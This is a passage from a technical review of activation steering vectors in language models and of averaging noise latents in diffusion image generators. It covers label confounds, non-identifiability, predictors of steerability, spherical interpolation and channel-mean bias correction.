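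Hiramatsu and colleagues instead split the mixed vector into components. They match each positive activation with the most similar negative one, subtract, and train a small sparse autoencoder on the differences. They steer with each of the resulting directions and have a language model describe the effect. They found components related to refusal in a vector computed from unsafe minus safe responses, and removing these components changed the model's behaviour in a targeted way.

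Such a decomposition has to separate the concepts completely. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) shows that if a method recovers the concepts only up to a linear mixture, each vector it finds may still change all of them. Undoing the mixture requires pairs that differ in a single concept, which the researcher already lacked.

### A vector that captured a label

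An unwanted difference can also come from the model's own answers. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (Yuan and Vlachos, 2026) examines a vector meant to repair a reasoning error in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The model had to decide whether one statement entails or contradicts another, and it answered "entailment" almost every time. It therefore got nearly all the entailments right, such as inferring "Bob is a friend of Alice" from "Alice is a friend of Bob". But it recognized none of 4,957 contradictions, such as "Alice is married to Bob" followed by "Alice is married to Alice".

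Yuan and Vlachos collected 100 contradictions that the model had classified correctly with examples in the prompt, and 100 that it had got wrong. The steering vector was the average activation for the successes minus the average for the failures. Using only contradictions kept the correct label constant, but every success ended with the label "contradiction" and every failure with "entailment", which made it impossible to tell correctness from the choice of label. Adding the vector at layer 13 of 16, and only for contradictions, raised accuracy on them to 100%.

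Better reasoning and a mere preference for the word "contradiction" would both produce that result. To distinguish them, Yuan and Vlachos ran a transfer test, applying the vector to 500 entailments of kinds that the model already handled well. Better reasoning should not have lowered accuracy on these, but accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4%, and the number of entailments that the model labelled as contradictions rose from 2 to 298.

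Further checks support the same conclusion. Steering only at the final label produced the full gain on contradictions, while steering only during the reasoning that the model wrote before the label produced no gain. On three other reasoning tests, adding a constant to the model's score for the label gave exactly the same accuracy as the vector. The problem also occurred with less artificial sentences. A vector built from errors on MNLI, a standard collection of more natural sentence pairs, reduced accuracy to 35.4% on items where it had been at least 95%.

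The paper is inconsistent about weaker steering. According to the text, no strength restored accuracy on the contradictions without ruining it on the entailments, but the figures show 100% accuracy at strengths from 0.25 to 1, and 68% at the strength of 1.5 used in the tests. If those figures cover both kinds of item, as the unsteered accuracy of 69.6% suggests, weaker steering towards "contradiction" corrected the model's answers on the contradictions without harming those on the entailments. That would still be a change in label preference, because the model would already have been able to tell the two kinds of item apart, but with its threshold in the wrong place.

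Yuan and Vlachos propose three remedies, which they did not test:

- Balance the successes and failures by class, so that both pools contain the two labels equally often. This is hard to do here, because the model produced no correct contradictions without help and very few wrong entailments.
- Remove from the vector its component along the output directions of the label words, which are the directions that raise or lower the model's scores for those words. If the vector contains nothing but a label preference, little will be left.
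- Add counterfactual examples with swapped labels, so that the contrast depends on the logical structure and not on the word.

Multiple-choice contrast pairs carry the same risk. If answer A always matched the behaviour and answer B always matched its opposite, the vector would also include the difference between the two letters. Using each letter for the behaviour in half of the questions cancels that difference.

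*The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) extends the suspicion to directions for correctness, safety and social bias in question answering generally. It argues that these directions follow the probabilities the model assigns to the candidate answers, and appear to represent the concept only when its labels agree with those probabilities. When the labels and probabilities disagree, the effect of a probe or steering vector can reverse. Similarly, probes trained on likely and unlikely text can do worse than chance at recognizing true statements.

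### Different vectors with the same effect

Even if steering succeeds and the contrast set is balanced, the vector may not be the one the model itself uses for the concept. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that behaviour alone cannot single out one vector. For a small steering strength α, the model's output scores change approximately linearly:

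o(h + αv) ≈ o(h) + αJv.

Here h is the activation, v is the steering vector, and o is the list of scores for all possible next tokens. The Jacobian J is the matrix of rates at which each score changes with each number in h. If a nonzero vector u satisfies Ju = 0, then J(v + cu) = Jv for any number c, so infinitely many vectors have the same effect as v. For example, if the output depended only on the first two of an activation's three numbers, (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 5) would steer identically, even though their cosine similarity is only about 0.2.

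The argument depends on a vector u that has no effect on the output for any prompt. Such a vector need not exist, because a model has far more output scores than numbers in an activation. As evidence that most directions have no effect, Venkatesh and Kurapath report that activations from 200 prompts in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct varied substantially in only about 60 of 4,096 dimensions. But the activations of 200 prompts cannot span more than 200 dimensions in any model. Pushing an activation in a direction where activations ordinarily hardly vary may also change the output. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not show these low-variance directions to be the ones the Jacobian maps to zero.

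Their behavioural tests do not depend on this estimate. They computed mean difference vectors for five traits, including formality and truthfulness, from 50 contrast pairs each, and then added random vectors at right angles to them. Classifiers rated the trait in texts produced with the original and altered vectors. The ratings differed on average by 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and differences under 0.2 are conventionally considered negligible. They also compared each mean difference with the direction of greatest variance in the same activations. The two vectors had cosines between −0.54 and 0.32, yet their effects on the trait differed by at most about 0.25 standard deviations. These small differences are less informative when neither vector moves the trait far from its unsteered level.

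Outputs with similar ratings for one trait can still differ. For formality in Qwen, adding a perpendicular vector as long as the steering vector moved the output scores by 40.9, almost as far as steering itself had moved them (43.7). Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasize that this addition moved the scores about 0.7 times as far in Qwen as replacing the steering vector with a random one did. But a random vector as long as the steering vector is √2 times as far from it as the altered vector is, so the ratio would be about 0.71 even if the model were equally sensitive in every direction. In Llama the ratios were lower, from 0.47 to 0.68, which is better evidence that the perpendicular additions matter less.

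Two vectors can have the same effect on a trait even when every direction affects the model. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, but adding either one moves an activation by 1 along the first axis. If the trait depends only on that axis, both vectors steer it equally well, even though they move the activation in opposite directions along the second axis.

Vectors found by training also vary. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes steering vectors trained to teach models what a code name such as "City 12345" stands for. The obvious candidate for such a vector is the activation for the real concept minus the activation for its code name. This difference also worked well in early layers, but the trained vectors had a very low cosine similarity with it. Retraining from different random starting points gave appreciably different vectors.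 However, *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) reports an attempt to replace a vector that improves mathematical reasoning with two others trained to be at right angles to it. Neither performed as well, so there is not necessarily an equally good substitute in an arbitrary direction.

Given these results, we can't conclude that a vector is the model's representation of formality just because adding it makes the model more formal. The results also weaken arguments that compare steering vectors by their cosine, since two vectors with a low cosine may still act through the same mechanism. Steering is no less useful, and Venkatesh and Kurapath call the limitation "representational, not functional". The mean difference isn't arbitrary either, because the contrast set and layer determine it completely, but it is still unclear which parts of it the model uses.

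Further behavioural tests can narrow the choice. A vector that mixes politeness with football may score as well on politeness as a clean one, but counting football words in the outputs would tell them apart, just as the label preference showed up on the entailments but not on the contradictions. No behavioural test, however, can distinguish two vectors that always produce the same outputs.

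## Why the same method works for some behaviours and fails for others

Steering can be unreliable even when the contrast set is balanced. Contrastive activation addition, the method of Panickssery and colleagues, changes some behaviours strongly and others hardly at all, even at the same layer and strength in the same model. Most of the evidence comes from Llama 2 7B Chat and the 36 data sets that Braun used to measure how quickly steering vectors stabilize. Each data set has 1,000 multiple-choice questions about one trait. For example, a question about short-sightedness offers the model a choice between 10 dollars now and 100 dollars after a week.

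### A third of the answers move the wrong way

The usual measure of success uses logits, the raw scores that a model gives to possible next tokens before it turns them into probabilities. For a question x,

m(x) = logit(matching answer) − logit(opposite answer),

and the effect of steering, Δm(x), is the value of m(x) with the vector added minus its value without it. An increase of 1 multiplies the odds of the matching answer over the opposite one by about 2.7, whether or not the model's final choice changes.

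Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, used this measure on 40 data sets, largely the same ones, in Llama 2 and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. They varied the vector's multiplier from −1.5 to 1.5 and defined steerability as the slope of the best-fit line through the resulting values of m(x). Unlike earlier work, they also looked at individual questions. In several data sets, almost half of the questions were anti-steerable, meaning that the vector moved the answer away from the intended behaviour. The two models largely agreed on which data sets were easy to steer (a rank correlation of 0.77), although they differ in size, architecture and training data.

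Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, computed vectors for the 36 data sets from 250 questions each and tested them on 500 others. About a third of all test questions were anti-steerable, meaning that the vector shifted the model's answer the wrong way, and this share ranged from 3% to 50% across data sets. In the six most steerable data sets, the average shift was between 2.12 and 3.15, depending on the prompt format, which multiplies the odds by roughly 8 to 23. In the six least steerable, about half of the questions were anti-steerable, and the average shift was negative for some formats.

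Part of this variation comes from the answer letters. Tan and colleagues randomized them, but the vectors still moved answers more easily towards one letter than the other, and the favoured letter differed between data sets. Suppose a vector raises m(x) by 0.5 through the behaviour itself and also raises the score of A relative to B by 1. Then m(x) rises by 1.5 when A is the matching answer and falls by 0.5 when B is. The average effect is still 0.5, but half the questions are anti-steerable. The preference for one letter and a similar preference for "Yes" or "No" together explained much of the variance in some data sets and little in others.

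Braun and colleagues compared seven formats for the training prompts, and none was clearly the best. The formats differed in whether the prompt included an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, five worked examples, or the answer letter. Vectors from all seven raised m(x) on average, although cosine similarities between vectors from different formats ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. Some of this difference in direction arises because the activations are recorded at different stages of the answer. If the prompt already contains the letter, the model is about to write the closing bracket, while in the other formats it is about to choose a letter. Vectors with a low cosine similarity can also have the same effect, as the non-identifiability results showed.

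In a longer thesis on the same experiments, Braun found that data sets that were hard to steer with one format were usually hard to steer with the others. For many pairs of formats, the correlation was above 0.8. The correlations were much weaker for individual questions, and the format with five worked examples correlated negatively with many of the others. So the difficulty of a data set is fairly stable across formats, but which of its questions move the wrong way depends on the vector.

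### Agreement and separation

Braun and colleagues found two properties of the training activations that predict how well a data set can be steered. One is directional agreement, the average cosine similarity between the individual differences and their mean, which is the steering vector. In an extreme case, n differences of length 1 are all at right angles to one another. By Pythagoras their sum has length √n, so their average has length 1/√n, and its cosine with each of them is also 1/√n. With 250 pairs that is 0.06, so the average has a definite direction but is nearly at right angles to every difference that went into it.

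More generally, if all differences d_i have the same length L and their average is v, the average of the products d_i·v is v·v, and therefore

average cosine = ‖v‖ / L.

When the differences disagree, their average is shorter because the parts that point in different directions cancel. Braun found that a typical difference was about twice as long as the steering vector in the most steerable data sets and more than four times as long in the least steerable ones. Because the differences within each data set were roughly equal in length, these ratios imply an agreement of about 0.5 in the best data sets and less than 0.25 in the worst. The average cosine between two randomly chosen differences is then about 0.25 in the best and 0.06 in the worst.

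Cancellation also shortens the vector when agreement is low. Since a multiplier of 1 adds the vector at its own length, a data set with low agreement gets a weaker push, and this alone may explain some of the correlation between agreement and effect size. However, length cannot explain the anti-steerable questions as long as the effect is roughly proportional to the push, because a shorter vector would then make the effect smaller without reversing it. The correlation between agreement and the share of anti-steerable questions, which Braun and colleagues also found, is therefore better evidence that direction matters.

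The other predictor is separation along the line through the two means. One projects all activations onto this line and computes the discriminability index,

d′ = |μ₊ − μ₋| / √(½(σ₊² + σ₋²)),

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the means of the projected activations with the matching and the opposite answer, and σ₊² and σ₋² are their variances. If both groups follow normal distributions with the same variance and d′ is 4, only about 2% of each group lies on the wrong side of the midpoint. With a d′ of 1, it is 31%. A higher d′ went with larger effects and fewer anti-steerable questions across the 36 data sets.

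Overlap between the groups does not by itself explain why answers move the wrong way. Steering moves every activation by the same amount in the same direction, so if the model's answer depended only on the position along this line, every question would respond in the intended direction, including those in the overlap. For a small push,

Δm(x) ≈ g(x)·v,

where g(x) is the gradient, the direction in activation space that raises m(x) fastest for that question. A question is anti-steerable if g(x) is more than 90 degrees from v. The gradients must therefore differ between questions, and low agreement and heavy overlap are at most signs that they do.

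Agreement between individual differences seems useful for comparing data sets in one prompt format, but unreliable for choosing a format. Braun found that adding instructions or worked examples made the differences agree much more. With an instruction and no answer letter, vectors from only ten pairs had a cosine above 0.9 with the vector from the full data. But these formats did not steer better. Braun notes that the test may have put them at some disadvantage, because its prompts resembled the plain format. Agreement probably rose because every pair contained the same two instructions. The contrast between them is a constant that adds to agreement whether or not the model uses it to choose an answer.

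### A signal-to-noise ratio in six models

All of these correlations come from one model at one layer. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended the analysis to six models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used 38 data sets: 26 on personality and attitudes, five on truth and seven on safety. For each combination of data set and layer, they compared steerability on held-out questions with several statistics of the training activations. Their main one is a signal-to-noise ratio,

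SNR = ‖μ‖² / (Tr Σ⁺ + Tr Σ⁻),

where μ is the steering vector and Σ⁺ and Σ⁻ are the covariance matrices of the two groups. The trace Tr adds up the variances in all dimensions, so the ratio counts variation in every direction as noise, while d′ counts only variation along the line between the means. Unlike directional agreement, it also ignores the pairing, and differences in topic between questions count against it even though they cancel within each pair.

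Bhattarai and Alhanai also tested manifold capacity and the intrinsic dimension of the differences. Manifold capacity is higher if the two groups stay separable after a random projection to few dimensions. Intrinsic dimension is roughly the number of independent directions in which the differences vary.

| Statistic | Range over six models | Controlling for data set | Controlling for layer |
|---|---|---|---|
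| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.69 to 0.82 / 0.62 to 0.79 | 0.74 / 0.56 | 0.74 / 0.72 |
| Directional agreement | 0.63 to 0.82 / 0.64 to 0.81 | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.68 / 0.71 |
| Manifold capacity | 0.47 to 0.76 / 0.54 to 0.66 | 0.47 / 0.40 | 0.60 / 0.67 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.16 to 0.39 / −0.08 to 0.29 | 0.33 / 0.20 | 0.07 / −0.05 |

(Each cell gives the ordinary correlation with steerability, then the rank correlation.)

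Controlling for the data set leaves only differences between layers, so a correlation that remains means the statistic helps to choose a layer. Controlling for the layer shows whether the statistic helps to tell an easy behaviour from a hard one. The signal-to-noise ratio does both. Directional agreement is about equally good, and its rank correlation was slightly higher in all six models, so Bhattarai and Alhanai go too far in calling the signal-to-noise ratio the best predictor throughout.

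Dividing by the noise matters more in some models than in others. On the personality data sets, the vector's squared length alone correlated with steerability at −0.03 in Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 0.70 for the full ratio. In the Qwen and Gemma models, the correlation for squared length alone was 0.60 to 0.72, and in the smaller Qwen model it was higher than the correlation for the ratio.

This may explain an apparently contrary result in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025). Bas and Novak steered the same Llama model towards 50 behaviours and found no relationship between separation and success (r = −0.045), but they measured separation as a raw difference, not divided by the spread. The studies differ in other ways too, since Bas and Novak worked at a single layer and had a language model rate free text. Their results depended heavily on the kind of behaviour.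 Steering scored slightly higher than a plain instruction for personality traits (90.8 against 87.9 out of 100) but much lower for imitating public figures such as Marie Curie (51.4 against 89.1). Bas and Novak suggest that a vector can strengthen a disposition but cannot easily supply knowledge that the context has not already activated.

To find out why the ratio predicts steerability, Bhattarai and Alhanai built artificial activations with a known true direction. Each activation was the sum of the target feature and 20 to 120 background features, drawn from a larger set of overlapping directions. Over 6,000 runs, the ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the cosine between the computed vector and the true direction. Its correlation with the number of active background features was only −0.33, and it had almost no correlation with how much the features overlapped. They conclude that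 the ratio probably predicts steerability because it tracks how well the computed vector recovers the true direction.

Much of the 0.91 follows from the arithmetic of averaging, though. If the background features are independent on the two sides and nearly at right angles to the target, n pairs give a vector whose cosine π with the true direction satisfies

π² ≈ 1 − 1/(n · SNR).

With the experiment's 400 pairs, a ratio of 0.01 corresponds to a cosine of 0.87. Ten times as many pairs would raise the cosine to about 0.98, while the ratio would fall slightly. So the simulation shows that a low ratio makes a direction hard to find from a limited sample. It doesn't cover the case where no single direction exists, because every artificial activation contains one.

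Bhattarai and Alhanai acknowledge that their results are correlations, and that an unknown third factor could cause both separation and steerability. They tested only contrastive activation addition on multiple-choice questions. They did not measure fluency, so a well-separated vector might steer strongly and still make the text less fluent.

### Reliable averages and unpredictable samples

None of these statistics predicts the effect on a particular question, but the average effect can still be reliable. Suppose the effects Δm(x) are normally distributed with a mean 0.43 standard deviations above zero. A third of the questions are then anti-steerable, but the average over 500 questions is nearly ten standard errors above zero, so a repeat of the experiment would almost always find a positive average effect.

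*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers a geometric explanation for the variation. It keeps the assumption that each concept has a fixed direction, but drops the assumption that the directions of independent concepts are perpendicular. A space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions, so if a model represents more than d concepts, some of their directions can't be perpendicular to each other.

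For each input, the axis of the cylinder is the vector from the current activation to one that would give a fluent output expressing the concept. A steering vector computed from many examples rarely points exactly along this axis for a new input, so it also has a component perpendicular to the axis. This component mixes contributions from the target concept and from other concepts. The target concept appears sooner where its own contribution dominates, but the other concepts delay or suppress it where theirs dominate. The directions around the axis therefore divide into favourable and unfavourable sectors, and the same steering vector can fall into a favourable sector for one input and an unfavourable one for another.

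The axis is not enough to locate the sectors, because different mixtures of concepts can add up to the same vector. Suppose three concepts have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). A difference of (1, 1) may then contain either one unit each of the first two concepts or 1.41 units of the third. Gao and colleagues prove that this makes it impossible to reliably infer the sector from the axis and the steering vector. The length of the perpendicular part can be computed, however, and it affects all inputs in a similar way.

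They tested the account on 100 concepts in Gemma-2B-IT and Llama 2 7B Chat. When they shrank the perpendicular part, the concept appeared only at higher steering strengths, but the text also stayed coherent for longer. They then compared pairs of inputs to test whether those with similar axes needed similar steering strengths before the concept appeared, as they should if similar axes implied similar sectors. The correlation was −0.034 and not significant. In the conference slides *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for LLM Steering*, Gao (2026) sums up the result as "Aggregate trends are reliable; single-sample outcomes are not."

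The lack of a correlation is weak support for this geometry, since a noisy measurement of when a concept first appears would also hide a correlation. The proof is also limited, because it rules out prediction only from the axis and the steering vector, and the input's full activations contain more information. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) describes an attempt to predict from hidden states, before the model finishes its response, whether steering will succeed in a given case.

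### Does "unsteerable" mean "not linear"?

Braun and colleagues conclude that steering is unreliable when the model does not represent the behaviour as a coherent direction. In an appendix, they add that such a direction may exist but the training data may fail to reveal it. Tan and colleagues had listed similar explanations for the behaviours they could not steer: small or poor data sets, a representation that is not linear, or several behaviours grouped under one name.

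A badly chosen layer could also make a linear concept look unsteerable. Tan and colleagues repeated their search over layers for the worst data sets, and the best layer was the same as before for almost all of them, so a bad layer is unlikely to explain these results. But layer choice mattered in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, where Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) searched for the best combination of layer and strength for each concept. They argue that a useful single vector often exists but takes a lot of searching to find. The best layer varied considerably between concepts, but tended to be one where the differences agreed closely at the end of the prompt. Searching only such layers cut the number of trials needed to get within 5% of the best result by 39.8% on average.

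A concept can also be present at a layer where steering does nothing. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) found five families of factual concepts that were detectable at layer 15 of Gemma-2-2B but not aligned with the model's output, and steering there had no effect. So a steering failure at one layer is poor evidence about how a model represents a concept, unless someone has also tried the other layers.

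Noise that is independent from pair to pair is a less convincing explanation, because averaging over 250 pairs removes most of it even in the least steerable data sets. Systematic flaws in the data are harder to rule out. Braun argues that better training data cannot solve the problem, because the same data sets failed in all seven formats. But all seven formats used the same questions, so if those questions test the behaviour badly, or test several things at once, every format has the same defect. The same data sets are hard to steer in both Llama and Qwen, which flawed questions could explain as well as a shared nonlinear representation could.

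Robertson and colleagues have a better way to tell noise from a real change of direction. They combined five pairs of contrasting prompts with 100 questions to get five differences for each question. If the five disagree on the same question, the wording of the prompts is adding noise, and a researcher can remove some of it by dropping inconsistent prompts or limiting the influence of unusually long differences. If the five agree within each question but change direction between questions, the direction rotates with the context. Concepts with more rotation needed more search (r = 0.44), and the best result it found was worse (r = −0.46). So rotation limits what a single vector can achieve, but it accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the best result.

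Even when the difference between activations changes direction from question to question, the representation may be linear. Suppose half of the questions in a data set give the difference (1, 2) and the other half give (1, −2). The average is (1, 0), which has a cosine similarity of only 0.45 with either. The data set may combine two behaviours, each with a good linear direction of its own. If the concept lay on a curve instead, the direction would change gradually across questions. Both cases lower the average agreement, so telling them apart requires checking whether the differences form a few tight groups or a continuous spread.

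Another of Braun's results seems to favour a linear representation but doesn't establish one. In the least steerable data sets, the two groups overlapped when projected onto the line through their means, yet linear discriminant analysis and logistic regression each found a direction that separated them almost completely. However, Braun plotted the same 1,000 activations used to fit these directions. In 4,096 dimensions, some direction will perfectly separate 1,000 points even if their labels are random, barring exact coincidences among the points. Showing that the separation is real would require testing the directions on new activations.

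Successful steering does not prove that a representation is linear either. Any smooth function is approximately linear in a small enough region, so a vector that works on questions like those in its training set shows only that the representation is roughly linear there. Tan and colleagues therefore also tested their vectors with changed prompts, such as a system message that encouraged the trait and a user message that discouraged it. Data sets that were steerable with the original prompts tended to remain so, with a rank correlation of 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen. But steering was weaker on average, and for several concepts the vector no longer worked well after a modest change to the prompt.

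## Averaging the noise latents of images: the loss of length

The steering vectors in the previous sections are averages that researchers add to an activation the model has computed. With image generators, researchers often use an average of images' noise latents as the model's input, hoping for a typical example of a category or a smooth transition between two pictures. Such an average is usually much shorter than the vectors the model was trained on, and the image comes out badly. Restoring the length solves most of the problem when only a few images are averaged, but not when many are.

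### Noise latents and their length

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it over, say, 50 steps. The starting noise, called a noise latent, is a list of L independent random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. It is an input, not an activation, but the same arithmetic applies. In deterministic versions, such as DDIM, the latent and the prompt determine the image. Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open model, works on a compressed form of the image with four channels. For a 512 × 512 pixel image, each channel has 64 × 64 numbers, so L is 16,384.

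The square of each number is 1 on average, so the squared norm is close to L and the norm is close to √L, which is 128 here. The norm has a standard deviation of about 0.7, so almost all latents lie in a thin shell around the origin, with norms between 126 and 130.

An average of independent latents falls inside this shell. By the √n rule, the average of N latents has a norm of about √(L/N), which is 91 for two latents and 16 for 64. The density of the normal distribution is highest at the centre of the shell. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, whose latents have 36,864 numbers, the logarithm of the density is about −33,900 for the zero vector and −52,300 for a typical latent. But the region around the centre is so small that random draws practically never land there, so the model was not trained on such inputs.

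Bodin, Stere and colleagues (2024), in *Linear Combinations of Latents in Generative Models*, tested linear interpolation and averaging of latents in Stable Diffusion 2.1. They took 50 photographs from each of 50 categories in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, and found a latent for each photograph. When they interpolated linearly between pairs from the same category, a classifier recognized the category in only 3.9% of the resulting images. For plain averages of 3 to 25 latents, the figure was 0.3%. Images from linear averages look washed out and lack detail, probably because the model turns the random variation in a latent into edges and textures, and averaging reduces that variation. An average of 64 latents has only an eighth of the usual standard deviation.

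### Spherical interpolation

The usual remedy for two latents is spherical linear interpolation, or slerp, which Ken Shoemake introduced in 1985 for animating rotations. It follows the arc between two vectors instead of the straight line:

slerp(a, b, t) = [sin((1−t)θ) / sin θ] · a + [sin(tθ) / sin θ] · b,

where θ is the angle between a and b, and t runs from 0 to 1. Two independent latents are almost at right angles, so θ is about 90 degrees. Halfway along, both weights are then sin 45° ≈ 0.71, compared with 0.5 in linear interpolation, and the result has the full norm of 128.

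Bodin and colleagues show that slerp preserves the distribution of the latents as well as their length. A weighted sum of independent standard normal numbers is itself normal, with variance equal to the sum of the squared weights. For slerp between two random latents, this sum is very close to 1 at every t, so each point on the arc has the same distribution as a new random latent. In their experiment, the classifier recognized 64.6% of the images from slerp.

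Slerp takes only two vectors, and extending it to more requires an iterative calculation. If the two inputs differ in length, vectors along the path can be longer or shorter than both. Saito and Matsubara, in *Image Interpolation with Score-based Riemannian Metrics of Diffusion Models*, report smoother transitions from curved paths derived from the diffusion model itself.

Not every model needs the correction. *Latent Diffusion Model without Variational Autoencoder* (2025) describes a newer design that produced natural images even from linear interpolations of random noise. This was a fairly mild test, because the midpoint of two latents is only 29% shorter than the latents themselves. Other recent methods still preserve the length of latents, and *Guided Trajectory Optimization with Sparse Scaling for Test-Time Diffusion* (2026) explains that it does so because generative models are highly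 sensitive to it.

### Why averages of many images still fail

For more than two latents, the simplest correction is to compute the linear average m and stretch it to the usual length:

z′ = √L · m / ‖m‖.

Landolsi and Kahl (2025), in *Addressing degeneracies in latent interpolation for diffusion models*, tested this on photographs of tree frogs from ImageNet. They found a latent for each photograph by inversion, which runs the deterministic process backwards, adding the noise that the network predicts instead of removing it. The result is a latent from which the network can approximately reproduce the photograph. They then averaged the latents of 2, 8, 32, 48, 64 and 96 frogs and generated an image from each average. The images from linear averages degraded quickly as the number of frogs increased. When they restored the norm, the images were good for small numbers of frogs but still degenerate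 for large ones.

This would not happen with truly random latents. The average of N random latents points in a random direction, so after stretching it is practically a new random latent, however large N is. Landolsi and Kahl concluded that inverted latents are not truly random, and found that the mean of each channel often differs slightly from zero. They modelled each latent as a small part d common to all images plus random noise:

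z_n = d + e_n.

Averaging leaves d as it was and shrinks the noise to a norm of about √(L/N). As long as d is small in comparison, stretching the average back to √L multiplies everything by √L / √(L/N) = √N. The result is

z′ ≈ √N · d + e′,

where e′ is the stretched average of the noise and behaves like a single random latent. The shared bias is now √N times as large as in any of the original latents.

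Suppose that the bias adds 0.05 to every number in a latent with L = 16,384. The approximation then gives slightly too high a value for large N, because d itself contributes to the norm:

| Number of images | Norm of the linear average | Bias after restoring the norm | Bias predicted by √N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 64 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 16 | 33 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 64 | 17 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
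| 256 | 10 | 0.62 | 0.80 |

In a random latent, the mean of a channel with 4,096 numbers typically differs from zero by about 0.016. A bias of 0.05 is therefore somewhat unusual, and one of 0.37 would practically never occur by chance.

Averaging reduces independent variation and keeps what the examples share, which is why mean difference vectors are useful for extracting a concept. But a noise latent should consist almost entirely of independent variation, so averaging latents reduces the part the model needs.

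Landolsi and Kahl measured the channel means of stretched averages for eight ImageNet categories. Apart from a few outliers, the means grew roughly in proportion to √N in both Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 3.5. They also tested several explanations for the bias:

- ImageNet categories may not match the model's own concepts, so that the latents of one category cluster together. But the images also degenerated when Landolsi and Kahl generated the frogs with the model itself, added a little noise to the pictures and inverted those.
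- In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the noising process stops slightly too early, and about 7% of the original signal remains in the final latent. Stable Diffusion 3.5 does not have this flaw, yet its averages degenerated too.
- The inversion may be too crude. Using 500 steps, or a more elaborate method called null-text inversion, did not solve the problem.

They suspect that the bias has several sources, including imperfect training of the network that predicts the noise. In another test, they shifted two channels in the top quarter of a latent by equal and opposite amounts, keeping the overall mean the same. The same shift after the last denoising step was hardly noticeable unless it was quite large, and it changed only that part of the picture. They concluded that the noise-predicting network is what reacts badly to unexpected channel means.

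Their remedy is to estimate d for each latent by taking the mean of each channel, then subtract it to get e. They average the d parts linearly, which keeps the bias at its original size. They also average the e parts, rescale that average to restore the norm, and add it to the averaged d. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, d is just four numbers per latent, one for each channel.

To measure the effect, they generated images from averages of N latents, with N up to 64, in ten categories. They used the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images, and the distance from the category's average in CLIP, a network that represents images by their content. With only the norm restored, both measures got much worse as N grew, and the decline began well before the images looked degenerate. Subtracting a single mean for the whole latent helped slightly, while subtracting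 one per channel helped a lot. The per-channel correction also improved averages of a few images that had looked acceptable without it. For large N, even the corrected averages gave oversaturated colours and lost detail, so channel means are probably not all that inverted latents share.

### What a latent needs besides the right length

If N grows without limit in the example above, the noise disappears and stretching turns the average into a vector of all ones. Bodin and colleagues tested vectors of this kind, which have the most likely norm for a random latent. Their probability density is also typical, because the density of a standard normal distribution depends only on the norm. But neither Stable Diffusion 2.1 nor Stable Diffusion 3 produced a realistic image from them.

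Matching the mean and variance was not enough either. Generation failed for a vector whose numbers rise steadily from first to last, and for random latents in which 5% of the numbers were five times too large, even after both were rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1. Bodin and colleagues therefore recommend a statistical test of the whole distribution. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test treats the numbers in a latent as a sample and measures how far their distribution is from a normal one. It rejected all of their failure cases and accepted real random latents. But it ignores the order of the numbers, so a random latent with its numbers sorted by size would also pass.

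Among the latents of 200 inverted photographs, many that reproduced their photograph well still failed the test, and their blends generally had the same defect. Choosing only latents that passed and also reproduced their photograph accurately avoided many of the poor blends. Accurate reproduction alone is therefore weak evidence that a latent will blend well. In an extreme case, with one inversion step and one generation step, every latent reproduced its photograph exactly, but a blend looked like two superimposed photographs. A classifier recognized the category in these unusable images at least about as often as in proper ones, so the accuracy figures above should be treated with some caution.

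*There and Back Again* (Staniszewski, Kuciński and Deja, 2024) identifies one source of the trouble, which is that the values in inverted latents for smooth areas of the picture, such as sky, vary too little and correlate with their neighbours. Most of the error in these areas arises in the first 10% of the inversion steps. The researchers generated images from 20,000 random latents, inverted them, and used slerp to interpolate between pairs of the original latents and between pairs of the inverted ones. Image quality stayed constant along the path between original latents, but fell towards the middle of the path between inverted ones, where the images also became less varied. Replacing the first 4% of the inversion steps with fresh random noise largely solved this, but made reconstruction slightly less accurate. Since both comparisons used slerp, the inverted latents were the cause of the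 problem. However, fresh noise may not remove a bias that later steps introduce, and the experiment did not test averages of many images.

Bodin and colleagues also generalized the length correction to any linear combination of latents. Let y be a combination with weights w_k of independent latents from a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ. Then y has mean αμ and covariance βΣ, where α is the sum of the weights and β the sum of their squares. The transformation

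z = (1 − α/√β) · μ + y/√β

restores the original distribution exactly. For latents with mean zero, one simply divides by √β. An average of 64 latents has β = 1/64, so the transformation multiplies it by 8. Stretching every average to exactly √L would remove the small natural variation in length, whereas this factor depends only on the weights and leaves that variation in place.

On ImageNet, the transformation reached 67.4% accuracy for interpolation, compared with 64.6% for slerp. For averages of 3 to 25 latents, the transformation reached 46.3%, stretching the average to length √L reached 44.6%, and plain averaging reached 0.3%. Most of the improvement therefore came from restoring the length. The guarantee holds only if the inputs are true random latents. A shared bias grows by a factor of √N under this transformation too, which may be why Bodin and colleagues often got blurry or distorted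 images from 10 or 25 latents with every method they tried.

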